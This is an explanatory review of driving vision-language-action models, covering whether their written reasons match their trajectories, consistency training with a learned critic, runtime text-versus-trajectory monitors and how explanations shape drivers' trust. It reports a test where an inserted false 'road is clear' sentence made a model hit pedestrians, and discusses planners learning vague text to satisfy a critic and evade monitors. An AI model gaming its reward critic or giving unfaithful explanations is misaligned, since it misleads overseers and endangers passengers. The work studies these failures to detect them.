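A driving VLA's text can explain its driving only if the model follows the text, so engineers might want every VLA to do so. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when the text is false. They placed an obstacle on the road and repeatedly inserted a sentence telling Alpamayo 1.5 to accelerate because the road was clear. With its own text, the model always stopped in these scenes. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car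 filled the lane, the false text had no effect.

False statements in the model's own text can also disrupt its driving. On an empty suburban road in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the team inserted the sentence about a clear road, the model finished the route every time.

ORION has the opposite problem. Within 10 meters of a red light, its text gave the right color in only 54 percent of the cases where it mentioned the light. A planner that followed the text would often run red lights. ORION's plan doesn't follow the text's meaning, so these errors don't affect the plan, but the text is also useless as an explanation.

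Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. Text can explain what the car does only if it influences the driving, but then errors in the text influence the driving too. They found no model that was both faithful and robust.

The crash trials probably exaggerate the danger. Researchers ran only four per condition, in a simulator unfamiliar to the model, and they wrote the false sentence themselves and repeated it at every step. Errors are also easier to catch when the text steers the car. If the model writes that the road is clear, a separate detector that has found a pedestrian can reveal the error before the car moves. With ORION, correcting the sentence would not reliably correct the plan.

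But the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Alpamayo generates its text from the same images that its trajectory decoder uses, and the trajectory followed the false sentence when the images showed a pedestrian, who fills little of the frame, but not when they showed a car blocking the lane. If the parked van half hides the woman at dusk, the model is more likely to generate the sentence that the road is clear, and its plan is more likely to follow that sentence.

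## Training and checking models for agreement between reasons and driving

If a driving VLA generates text saying that the car will stop but plans a trajectory that keeps it moving, passengers get a false explanation and may be in danger. Developers can train the model so that its text and trajectory agree more often. They can also leave the model unchanged and use separate software to compare the two while the car drives.

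### Better trajectories without better reasons

Reinforcement learning that rewards good trajectories might improve a model's stated reasons as a side effect. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested this on two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged, for 200 recorded scenes, whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The team separately measured which version's trajectory was closer to the recorded drive.

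Sideways errors fell most reliably where the annotator preferred the later version's text. But they also fell where both texts misdescribed the scene about equally badly, and even where the annotator preferred the earlier version's. Foutter and colleagues conclude that the link between better reasoning and better planning is weak and inconclusive.

This doesn't show that the planner ignores its text. The sentence "stop for the pedestrian" could stay the same while the model gets better at turning it into smooth braking. The team also divided the 200 scenes into six categories, so some comparisons use only a few scenes.

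### A chain with five checks

Foutter and colleagues want every step of the reasoning to follow from the step before. Their own planner writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a maneuver from a fixed list (z₃), then outputs a trajectory (a) of 24 waypoints over six seconds. With o for the images and other inputs, an ideally faithful planner would satisfy

P(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

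If someone overwrote "lane keeping" with "turn right" in such a planner, the car would turn right regardless of the images. No car could drive by following the formula literally, because "yield, lane keeping" doesn't contain the distance to the crossing or the curve of the lane. A usable planner must also use the images to compute the trajectory, so it can only approximate the formula.

Overwriting text throughout training would be impractical, so the team checks instead whether five pairs of steps fit together:

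| Pair | Question at the pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|
| Image and description | Is there really a woman on the crossing? |
| Description and justification | Does the described scene support letting her pass? |
| Justification and maneuver | Does "yield" fit that justification? |
| Maneuver and trajectory | Does the planned path yield? |
| Justification and trajectory | Does the planned path do what the justification states? |

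They prove that a planner that satisfies the formula must pass all five checks if the judge of each pair makes no mistakes. They also point out that a planner can pass all five without satisfying the formula. Suppose the planner at the crossing stops because of the brake lights but writes that a woman is crossing, that the car should let her pass and that it will yield. All five pairs fit, but if an engineer replaced the text with "keep speed", the car would still stop. ORION comes close to this, since Nguyen and colleagues found that its text agreed well with its driving but that the meaning of the text had no effect on the driving.

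The proof that faithful planners must pass the checks holds only if a step that depends on the previous one also follows sensibly from it. But a model can reason badly and still act on its reasoning. For example, text about nonexistent speed bumps probably helped keep Alpamayo 1.5 stuck in the simulator. That text would fail the first check, and penalizing it could remove an accurate report of the model's mistake.

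### Pinocchio as a reward

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check the pairs automatically. It is a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that a pair is consistent. Its 40,000 training examples came in equal parts from existing annotations, the planner's own outputs, records with one part swapped in from another scene, and records with a deliberately written contradiction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled them all. On 100 examples that four people also labeled, Gemini agreed with the majority 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the pair. On new examples, Pinocchio reached 87 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent pairs).

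The labels for the second pair don't quite match its definition. Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written description, so a justification that cites a woman the description never mentions could pass.

During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward was

reward = −ADE + Σᵢ ln pᵢ + format score

where pᵢ is Pinocchio's probability that pair i is consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.05, the sum is −3.42, which costs the planner as much as 2.9 meters of extra average displacement error. Four good links can't make up for a broken one.

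The team trained the planners on about 100,000 scenes, mostly to see whether this reward improved on others. They then tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, which was absent from the training data, and used Gemini to judge consistency. The "general judge" in the table is an off-the-shelf model that grades the text against a reference, much like the text reward in *Alpamayo-R1*.

| Training | ADE | All five pairs consistent | Description fits image | Maneuver fits trajectory |
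|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Reward for trajectory | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Reward from general judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Reward for trajectory and from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

Foutter and colleagues report that Pinocchio improved faithfulness by 4 percent over the general judge and 18 percent over the trajectory reward, but these figures are percentage-point differences in consistency. On American scenes the differences were 2.4 and 17.4 points. Rewarding the trajectory alone had already raised consistency by almost 16 points, so some of the mismatches were probably just bad driving. Pinocchio's advantage over the general judge came from the pairs that involve the trajectory, while the general judge produced better scene descriptions.

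### Better reasons or better-sounding ones

A planner rewarded for a critic's approval may learn to write whatever the critic approves of. The risk is considerable here because Gemini both labeled the critic's training data and scored the results. Gemini's instructions count a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about the car's motion. "Proceed with care near the crossing" would pass whether or not the car stops. The planner can't be vague in the maneuver check because it has to pick from a fixed list, but it could learn to pick the maneuver that fits a trajectory it would have planned anyway.

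Some of the evidence suggests that training changed the driving too. The team used Gemini to paint a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, into 66 scenes and to judge how each planner's output changed. The trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes with Pinocchio's planner and in 16 with the planner trained only on trajectories. The text responded properly in 12 and 11 scenes, respectively. If training had only polished the text, we would expect the text to improve more than the trajectory.

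The headline result from this test is weaker. Pinocchio's planner got full marks for text and trajectory responding together in 7.6 percent of the 66 scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. That is 1.6 times the rate, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The best planner still fell short in 61 scenes.

Fixed rules are harder for a model to exploit than a learned critic. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, used such rules to reward a model that chooses maneuvers but doesn't plan trajectories. If the model's text lists an obstacle in the car's path, for example, the maneuver must be to slow down or stop. The share of complex scenes that passed all the rules rose from 62 percent after supervised training to 97 percent after training with the reward.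 Because the same rules served as reward and test, this mainly shows that the model learned the rules. On unfamiliar kinds of scenes, the share averaged 85 percent. The model could have passed more often by leaving obstacles out of its text, but it also got better at naming the right objects. Before any driving training, the same model passed the rules 72 percent of the time but chose the right maneuver in only 18 percent of scenes, so consistency between text and maneuver doesn't show that a model drives well.

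*WorkDrive* (2026) uses a simpler reward, which compares the stated maneuver with the average curvature of the trajectory. None of these rewards requires the trajectory to depend on the text. Results for Alpamayo 1.5 from Nguyen and colleagues and from Manalu and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that agreement training still encourages this dependence.

The direct test would be to edit the text of the planner trained with Pinocchio and measure whether its trajectory changes, but Foutter and colleagues don't report one. They did try a reward more closely tied to this dependence, which was higher when the planner's trajectory was more probable given its own text than given text for a different maneuver. The planner trained with that reward scored only 43.9 percent on consistency, about the same as with the trajectory reward alone. It may still have followed its text more closely, because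 the consistency score doesn't measure that.

### Several trajectories for the same scene

A planner can ignore its text during training because ordinary driving data has only one decision and one trajectory for each scene. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) therefore trained a planner on several trajectories for the same scene.

The driver's decision (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) is read from the next three seconds of each recording. For each alternative decision, software moves the car along the same path at different speeds and discards the versions that would hit another road user or break a traffic rule. The remaining versions all have the same images, so the planner must rely on the decision to tell which trajectory to produce.

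In closed-loop simulation, the planned trajectory contradicted the stated decision in 1.8 percent of frames. Forcing a different decision on the planner made the trajectory follow that decision in at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive, the earlier model that the new one builds on. Leaving the alternative trajectories out of training raised the mismatch rate from 2 to 25 percent but hardly changed the error against recorded drives (1.19 and 1.20 meters), so measuring that error alone would not have revealed the difference.

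Forcing a decision is an intervention, so it gives much better evidence than a critic's approval that the trajectory depends on the text. But this test covers only the decision about speed, not the reason given for it. The car's actual motion also differed from the stated decision in 52.4 percent of frames, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the car replanning while driving.

The model uses its own perception to rule out unsafe decisions, so if it fails to detect the woman, it may choose "keep speed", and the trajectory will follow that decision.

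### Comparing text and trajectory during the drive

A monitor in the car could compare the text with the trajectory and raise an alarm when they disagree. This can be useful even if the text doesn't affect the plan, because a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested the idea on 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, collected in simulated drives through reconstructions of real streets. They released the outputs and their labels as DriveAlignBench.

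Annotators first judged, without seeing the trajectory, whether each text was reliable. Its claims had to fit the scene, its maneuver had to be safe, and its reasons had to support the maneuver. Fifty texts, a third of the total, failed, and 43 of them misdescribed the scene. One, for instance, placed a car ahead in the same lane when it was in the next lane. The text was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and three of eight cases of yielding.

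Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a trajectory that did not carry out the stated maneuver. Seven of these 26 plans were unsafe (27 percent), compared with two of the 74 matching plans (3 percent). This association is unlikely to be due to chance, since a random spread of the nine unsafe plans would put seven or more among the mismatches only about once in 1,000 times. However, one annotator assigned most of the labels for both consistency and safety, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

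### Measuring motion relative to the lane

Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The simplest converts the text and the trajectory into labels such as "steer left" and compares the labels. Its F1 score was only 0.38. The next gives an AI judge the text and the waypoints, measured relative to the car's initial heading. The judge rates their consistency from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Like the left-or-right test of Alpamayo, this monitor can misclassify following a bend in the road as a sideways maneuver.

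The third monitor adds a map. Among the routes the car could take, it selects the one with the smallest value of

Σₖ eₖ²

where eₖ is the distance of waypoint k from the center of the lane. It then gives the judge these distances along with the waypoints. In one case, Alpamayo wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its trajectory ended 6.58 meters to the right of the initial heading. Without the map, the judge called this a contradiction. But the lane itself curved right, and the car moved from 0.96 meters right of the lane's center to 0.54 meters left of it, as the text stated.

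The extra information helped all four judges:

| Judge | F1, waypoints only | F1, with lane position | False alarms on 74 matching plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 → 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 → 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 → 4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 → 22 |

The team also adapted the instructions and examples for the third monitor, so the lane measurements may not account for the whole gain. The judges still lacked the positions of other vehicles. One flagged a plan to "keep distance" because the car accelerated slightly, although it had no data to show whether the gap was closing.

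### Alarms and unsafe plans

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Fourteen of the 18 safe plans it flagged had real mismatches that would have done no harm. A simple monitor that ignores the text and checks for road users within two seconds' reach flagged four unsafe plans and 33 safe ones.

The two unsafe plans that the monitor missed matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed them. Yu and colleagues picked another 15 unsafe plans by hand from hazardous scenes, and five of those also matched their text. They tested the monitors only on texts that people had already found reliable, but a car on the road wouldn't have that filter. The 50 texts excluded as unreliable came with eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the whole set.

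Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but a check with DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds. A car moving at 6 meters per second covers 22 meters in that time, more than twice the distance to the crossing in the running example. Jev needed only about a tenth of a second, but was the least accurate judge.

The team chose scenes for variety, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary driving. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A second annotator independently labeled only ten of the 150 outputs, agreeing on reliability in nine and on consistency and safety in all ten. For the hand-picked hazardous scenes, the second annotator agreed with only 13 of 19 reliability labels.

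Training for agreement could make such a monitor less useful. If a planner that has missed the woman also learns to write that the road is clear, its text and trajectory will match, and the monitor won't raise an alarm.

After an alarm, the car still has to choose what to do. Yu and colleagues scored alarms only on recorded outputs, so the alarms did not affect the driving. Following the written decision over the trajectory would be a poor general rule, because when MindDrive's decision and trajectory conflicted on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues found that the decision was wrong in 71 percent of cases and the trajectory in 13 percent.

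## What justified trust is and how it is measured

An alarm, a heat map or a sentence on the dashboard helps a driver only if it improves their decisions about when to let the car drive and when to take over. Psychologists studied the same decision in pilots and factory operators before cars had neural networks, and most research on drivers builds on their work.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

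Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust influences reliance most when the automation is too complex to understand fully, as a deep neural network is for the driver of an automated car.

Misuse is relying on automation in situations it can't handle, such as leaving the car in control when it has not detected the woman at the crossing. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have worked, such as braking at every crossing although the car was about to stop. Kraus (2019) notes in *The more you know* that neither occurs when trust is calibrated.

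A driver's trust can match a car's average reliability and still be of little use. Suppose a car handles 99 percent of crossings by day and 81 percent at night, and the driver expects it to handle 90 percent of both. If half the crossings are at night, the driver is right on average but too wary by day and too relaxed at night. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. This driver's trust has no resolution because it is the same by day and at night.

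### Trust that would fall if the car got worse

Calibration concerns the level of trust, but the source of that trust matters too. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, and unwarranted otherwise. The test is an intervention like those researchers use on planners, but with a person's trust as the output. It checks whether the trust would fall if someone made the system less trustworthy.

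Two passengers may trust a car that stops reliably at crossings for different reasons. One has watched it stop in rain, at dusk and in heavy traffic, while the other has heard a calm voice give a sensible reason for every stop. If a software update makes the car brake late for pedestrians but leaves the voice unchanged, the first passenger's trust should fall after a few late stops, while the second's may not. The second passenger's trust was unwarranted even before the update, when the car deserved it, because it depended on the voice rather than on how the car braked.

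When Kim, Son and colleagues removed certain units from a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model, its written explanations stayed intact but its trajectories got worse. To test whether such explanations produce unwarranted trust, researchers could randomly assign people to a good planner or a deliberately weakened one, with equally fluent explanations for both. If the two groups trusted their cars equally, that trust could not have come from how well the cars drove.

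Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted. It is warranted when a driver distrusts a car because it has missed cyclists, but may not be when the reason is the car's brand.

### Questionnaires

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this car", usually on a numbered scale. The answers capture the attitude itself, which cameras and brake sensors cannot record. But they also reflect much besides trust in the car. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviews evidence that personality, culture, earlier experience and news reports affect trust in automated cars. A difference between two groups therefore means little unless researchers assigned people to them at random.

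A single overall trust score also does not show which situations people had in mind or which feeling they were reporting. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) measured comfort, reliance, satisfaction and driving confidence separately when studying the effect of wrong explanations.

The most serious problem is how researchers interpret the score. Suppose an explanation raises average trust from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 7. The increase is good if people had been too wary of a reliable car, but dangerous if they already trusted an unreliable one too much. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how well the car drives. An unchanged score is just as ambiguous. In one experiment that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite, fog had no significant effect on drivers' trust, but trust should have fallen only if the fog made the car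 less reliable.

Developers understandably want higher trust scores, since people who don't trust a car won't ride in it. If the car crashes less than human drivers do, their reluctance may even lead to avoidable deaths. A trust score isn't evidence that the car crashes less, so developers have to show that separately with evidence about the car.

### Takeovers, gaze and predictions

Researchers can instead record when people brake, steer or switch the system off. They can then judge each takeover right or wrong by whether the car would have coped in that situation without it. In a simulator, they can find this out by running the scene again without the takeover, but on a road they usually can't.

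Reliance still doesn't reveal the driver's motive. A driver may take over because they enjoy driving, or leave the car in charge because they aren't paying attention. Lee and See also point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, and a log of takeovers would miss a driver who leaves the car in charge but holds a foot over the brake. Simulators add another difficulty, because vulnerability is part of what trust means and nobody can get hurt in a simulator. Robotaxi passengers can't take the wheel, so their reliance shows in choices such as whether to book another ride.

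An eye tracker records where the driver looks. Drivers who trust the car may watch the road less, but tired drivers also look away. Gaze is more informative about whether the driver has noticed a particular hazard. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose using it to decide when to explain. An explanation is redundant if the car slows for a pedestrian the driver has looked at, but could be critical if the driver has missed the pedestrian. They also note that this measure fails when a driver looks straight at a hazard, such as a mattress on a motorway or a horse at an intersection, without grasping what it means for the car.

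In a prediction task, people see a scene and say what the car will do, and researchers compare their answers with what it does. This tests people's mental model, their working idea of how the car decides. Unlike a trust rating, a prediction has a correct answer. The 40 people who predicted a flawed classifier's decisions in the *OCTET* study did a task of this kind. The task doesn't measure how people act, and a driver who knows that the car overlooks cyclists may still be slow to brake for one. Someone can also score well by always giving the most common answer, as with CW-Net's concept labels.

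### Relying on the car in the right situations

A better measure of reliance counts the situations the car can handle separately from those it can't. In an invented example, a driver meets 100 situations. The car can handle 90 and would fail in the other 10 unless the driver took over.

| | Relies, car copes (of 90) | Relies, car fails (of 10) | Relies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 7 | 77 |
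| Explanation A | 85 | 9 | 94 |
| Explanation B | 85 | 3 | 88 |

Two rates and their difference describe the driver's behavior:

appropriate reliance = (situations relied on that the car handles) / (all situations the car handles)

over-reliance = (situations relied on in which the car fails) / (all situations in which the car fails)

discrimination = appropriate reliance − over-reliance

| | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance | Discrimination |
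|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Explanation A | 94% | 90% | 4 points |
| Explanation B | 94% | 30% | 64 points |

Both explanations make the driver rely on the car more, and a questionnaire might well show higher trust for both. But only B helps the driver distinguish the two kinds of situation. A might be a reassuring sentence that appears regardless of what the car has detected, while B might be a display of what it has detected, so that the driver notices when the woman is missing.

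Counting correct decisions would make A look like an improvement and hide its problem. A decision is correct if the driver relies on the car when it can handle the situation or takes over when it would fail. The driver makes 73 correct decisions without an explanation, 86 with A and 92 with B. A driver who never took over would make 90, more than with A, but would catch none of the failures. Matching average trust to average reliability is not a safer goal. A driver who relied on the car in 90 situations picked at random would, on average, rely on it in 81 of the 90 it can handle and 9 of the 10 it can't. Both rates are 90 percent, so discrimination would be zero.

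Discrimination gives the two rates equal weight, although a needless takeover is a nuisance and an uncaught failure may cause a crash. Compared with no explanation, A prevents 15 needless takeovers but adds two uncaught failures. It therefore does more harm than good if an uncaught failure is more than 7.5 times as bad as a needless takeover.

Real experiments also need many more failures than this example has. With ten separate failures per condition, a gap as large as 7 versus 3 would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time. Researchers can make a simulated car fail more often, but its drivers may then become more watchful than they would be in a real car.

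### A safety record as grounds for trust

A skeptic may object that justified trust shouldn't be based on explanations. Most people who board an airliner can't explain how its autopilot works, but they have good reason to trust it because airliners so rarely crash. By the same reasoning, a passenger should judge an automated car by how often it crashes, whether or not it can explain its decisions.

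There is now enough driving to make this argument with numbers. The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the five urban areas where it has driven most. Through June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The estimate for human drivers is 3.77, so the reduction is

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

It is 95 percent for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The human rate for injury crashes includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo also weights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

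A separate study supports the result. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage, but its researchers judged the crashes themselves.

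Trust based on such a record passes the test for warranted trust, because the record would be worse if the cars had crashed more. A fluent explanation may sound the same however often they crashed. On the general question of whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, the skeptic is right that no heat map or written reason is evidence comparable to the crash record.

### What the average leaves open

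An average doesn't show which situations are most dangerous, and the benefit in Waymo's figures varies a great deal by type of crash. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard to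 public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, even a crash record that included freeways would not have shown them. The 82 percent figure and the DMV's order are therefore compatible, since a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous near traffic cones.

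A record also describes software that may no longer be in use. By November, Waymo's cars were again entering freeway closures. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over a software fault that could take them into closed freeway construction zones, as Claims Journal reports in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Freeway rides had resumed gradually from late July. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and the cars make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

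Waymo pools crash data from its software versions because smaller samples give less certain results. At Waymo's average rate, a new version would have about two injury crashes in its first three million miles. A version twice as dangerous would have about four, but even an average version would have four or more about one time in seven. Waymo therefore judges new versions before release using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the system is safe enough to drive.

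The freeway incidents are better evidence for keeping records by situation than for explaining decisions. The DMV acted on reports of what the cars did and didn't need to know why, and nothing here shows that explanations would have prevented the incidents. Explanations become useful when someone has to fix the fault. A car might enter a closure because it missed the cones, or because it detected them and misjudged which lanes were closed. These faults need different repairs, and engineers could tell them apart by intervening on the scene or on the planner's internal features.

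### Evidence for different users

The main decision robotaxi passengers make is whether to get in, so they need a safety record for the kind of trip they are taking. Reimer argues that companies should also be open about their cars' limitations, including the need for remote staff to help cars in difficulty, so that passengers can calibrate their trust. An explanation during the ride may reassure passengers, but it is weak evidence that the ride is safe.

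Engineers need faithful explanations to make repairs, and regulators need evidence from before and after a release. To get a permit in California, companies must submit a safety case and complete 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Once the cars are in service, regulators also need crash reports and mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies did not publish their miles.

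Drivers who supervise a partly automated car have the hardest task. They must repeatedly judge, within seconds, whether the car is handling the situation, so they need help distinguishing the situations it can handle from those it can't. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising makes it harder for them to stay attentive and that many of them trust the technology too much. They can't use Waymo's record to judge their own cars, because those cars use different systems and depend on a human to catch failures.

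## What explanations do to the trust of drivers and passengers

Explanations might help drivers supervise automated cars. Researchers have tested this mostly in driving simulators, by changing what a message contains, when it arrives or whether it is true. In most of these experiments the car never makes a driving mistake, so they can show whether an explanation raises or lowers trust, but not whether it helps people notice that a car is about to fail.

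### Stating the action or the reason

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared spoken messages about automatic braking. Sixty-four students at Stanford University each drove a simulated 12-kilometer course for about half an hour. They controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking" and another quarter heard "Obstacle ahead". Others heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and the rest heard nothing.

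Students who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car higher for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Their scores averaged 24.3, compared with 21.4 for the others. The scores appear to be sums of four ten-point ratings, so the difference is about 0.7 points per rating, or 0.57 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues treat this difference as one in trust, although a driver could find a car dominant without trusting it.

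The results for the drivers' feelings are less clear. The team reports that the combined message made drivers feel most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. But they describe higher scores on the scale as meaning better feelings, and the drivers reported to feel worst averaged 15.6, while those reported to feel best averaged 11.8. The team may have described the scale the wrong way around. They also report a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.

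Only one of six measures of safe driving differed significantly, the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road. The average was 2.8 with "Car is braking" and 1.1 with the combined message. For students who did not hear the action, hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that the bare announcement made drivers passive, as if the car were responsible for the steering too, but they did not test whether drivers felt less responsible. With six measures, chance alone would produce a result this strong on at least one about 6 percent of the time.

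In one study, drivers most liked a message that gave only the reason, but they drove most safely with one that combined the reason with other information, which they apparently disliked. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred more information, although it may have slowed their response to hazards. The two studies differ on how much drivers should be told, but in both, drivers' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them drive.

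### Before or after the maneuver

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulator at the University of Michigan. The simulated car drove itself and needed no supervision. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. On one drive the car gave no explanations. On the other three it explained each action seven seconds in advance, explained it within a second afterward, or gave the reason in advance and asked for permission to act.

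Trust ratings were highest when the car explained its action beforehand and then acted without asking permission. The type of drive accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in trust after removing differences between people. Averaged over the two explanation timings, trust was not significantly higher with an explanation than without one (p = 0.48). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. People considered the car that asked permission less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted, but ranked the two about equally when asked which they trusted most.

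Du and colleagues conclude that an explanation can raise trust only if the car gives it before acting. They note that earlier studies found higher trust with advance explanations, while one with explanations afterward did not. But a weakness of their own experiment is that each drive had different events. A truck that stopped abruptly appeared only on the drive with explanations afterward, and it could have lowered trust by itself.

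Seven seconds is also more notice than many hazards allow. At 6 meters per second, a car covers 42 meters in that time, but the woman in the running example steps off the curb when the car is 10 meters from the crossing. Supervising drivers most need help with sudden hazards, but a car can give early notice only of planned actions, such as a change of route.

### Showing what the car has detected

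A display can avoid part of this problem by showing other road users before the car has to respond to them. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed reality to test such displays in real vehicles. They compared showing what the car perceived, where its attention lay, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. The perception display improved ratings of trust, safety, usability and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reasons for the car's actions.

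This does not necessarily conflict with the Stanford students' preference for reasons. A passenger who sees the display mark a pedestrian on a crossing can guess why the car is about to slow down. The higher ratings don't show whether passengers would notice if the display failed to show a pedestrian on the crossing.

Showing displays constantly can overwhelm people, and Kim and colleagues found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show them. In the follow-up study *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues collected data on when passengers want explanations. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a review which found that augmented-reality displays can improve trust, acceptance and driving safety. The review also called for research on long-term use and on the systems' reliability.

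### Wrong explanations of correct driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effects of incorrect explanations when the car itself drives well. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated driving clips of 10 to 30 seconds. The participants' average age was 23.6, and 74 percent were women. Each person watched nine scenes three times, and only the explanation changed. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the correct action but named a cyclist as the reason. The third gave the same wrong reason and also the wrong action, merging right.

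| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All differences between the versions are statistically significant (p < 0.001). When the stated action would have caused a crash, satisfaction and confidence were nearly half a point lower than when it would have been harmless.

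Confidence in the driving fell by more than two points although the driving was identical. Whether that drop was justified depends on how the car produces its explanations, which a passenger can't tell. If the planner uses the same detections as the explanation, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is evidence of a fault that could affect the driving in another scene, so confidence should fall. If the text comes from a separate process that doesn't influence the driving, the error may reveal little about how well the car drives. ORION, for instance, often gave the wrong color for a traffic light, but its plan did not depend on what the text meant.

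Because the car always drove correctly and lawfully, everyone who preferred to take control was rejecting automation that worked. Measured by these stated preferences, appropriate reliance fell from 36.5 to 16 percent. Over-reliance can't be calculated because the car never failed.

Kaufman and colleagues advise developers to use explanation systems only if they are confident the explanations are accurate, or potentially not at all. But every clip had an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong one is worse than none. Watching a scene three times with different explanations also draws attention to the errors, which may be why participants later rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their choices than the car's driving ability. Their general trust in automated cars did not change significantly over the session, though they felt they understood the cars'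 decisions less well than before.

### How danger and difficulty changed the ratings

The participants also rated how dangerous and how difficult each scene was. For each extra point of danger on a ten-point scale, comfort fell by 0.43 points and the share of people who would rely on the car fell by 7.4 percentage points. Reliance rose by 6 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty, and Kaufman and colleagues suggest this is because people doubted they could do better themselves in difficult situations.

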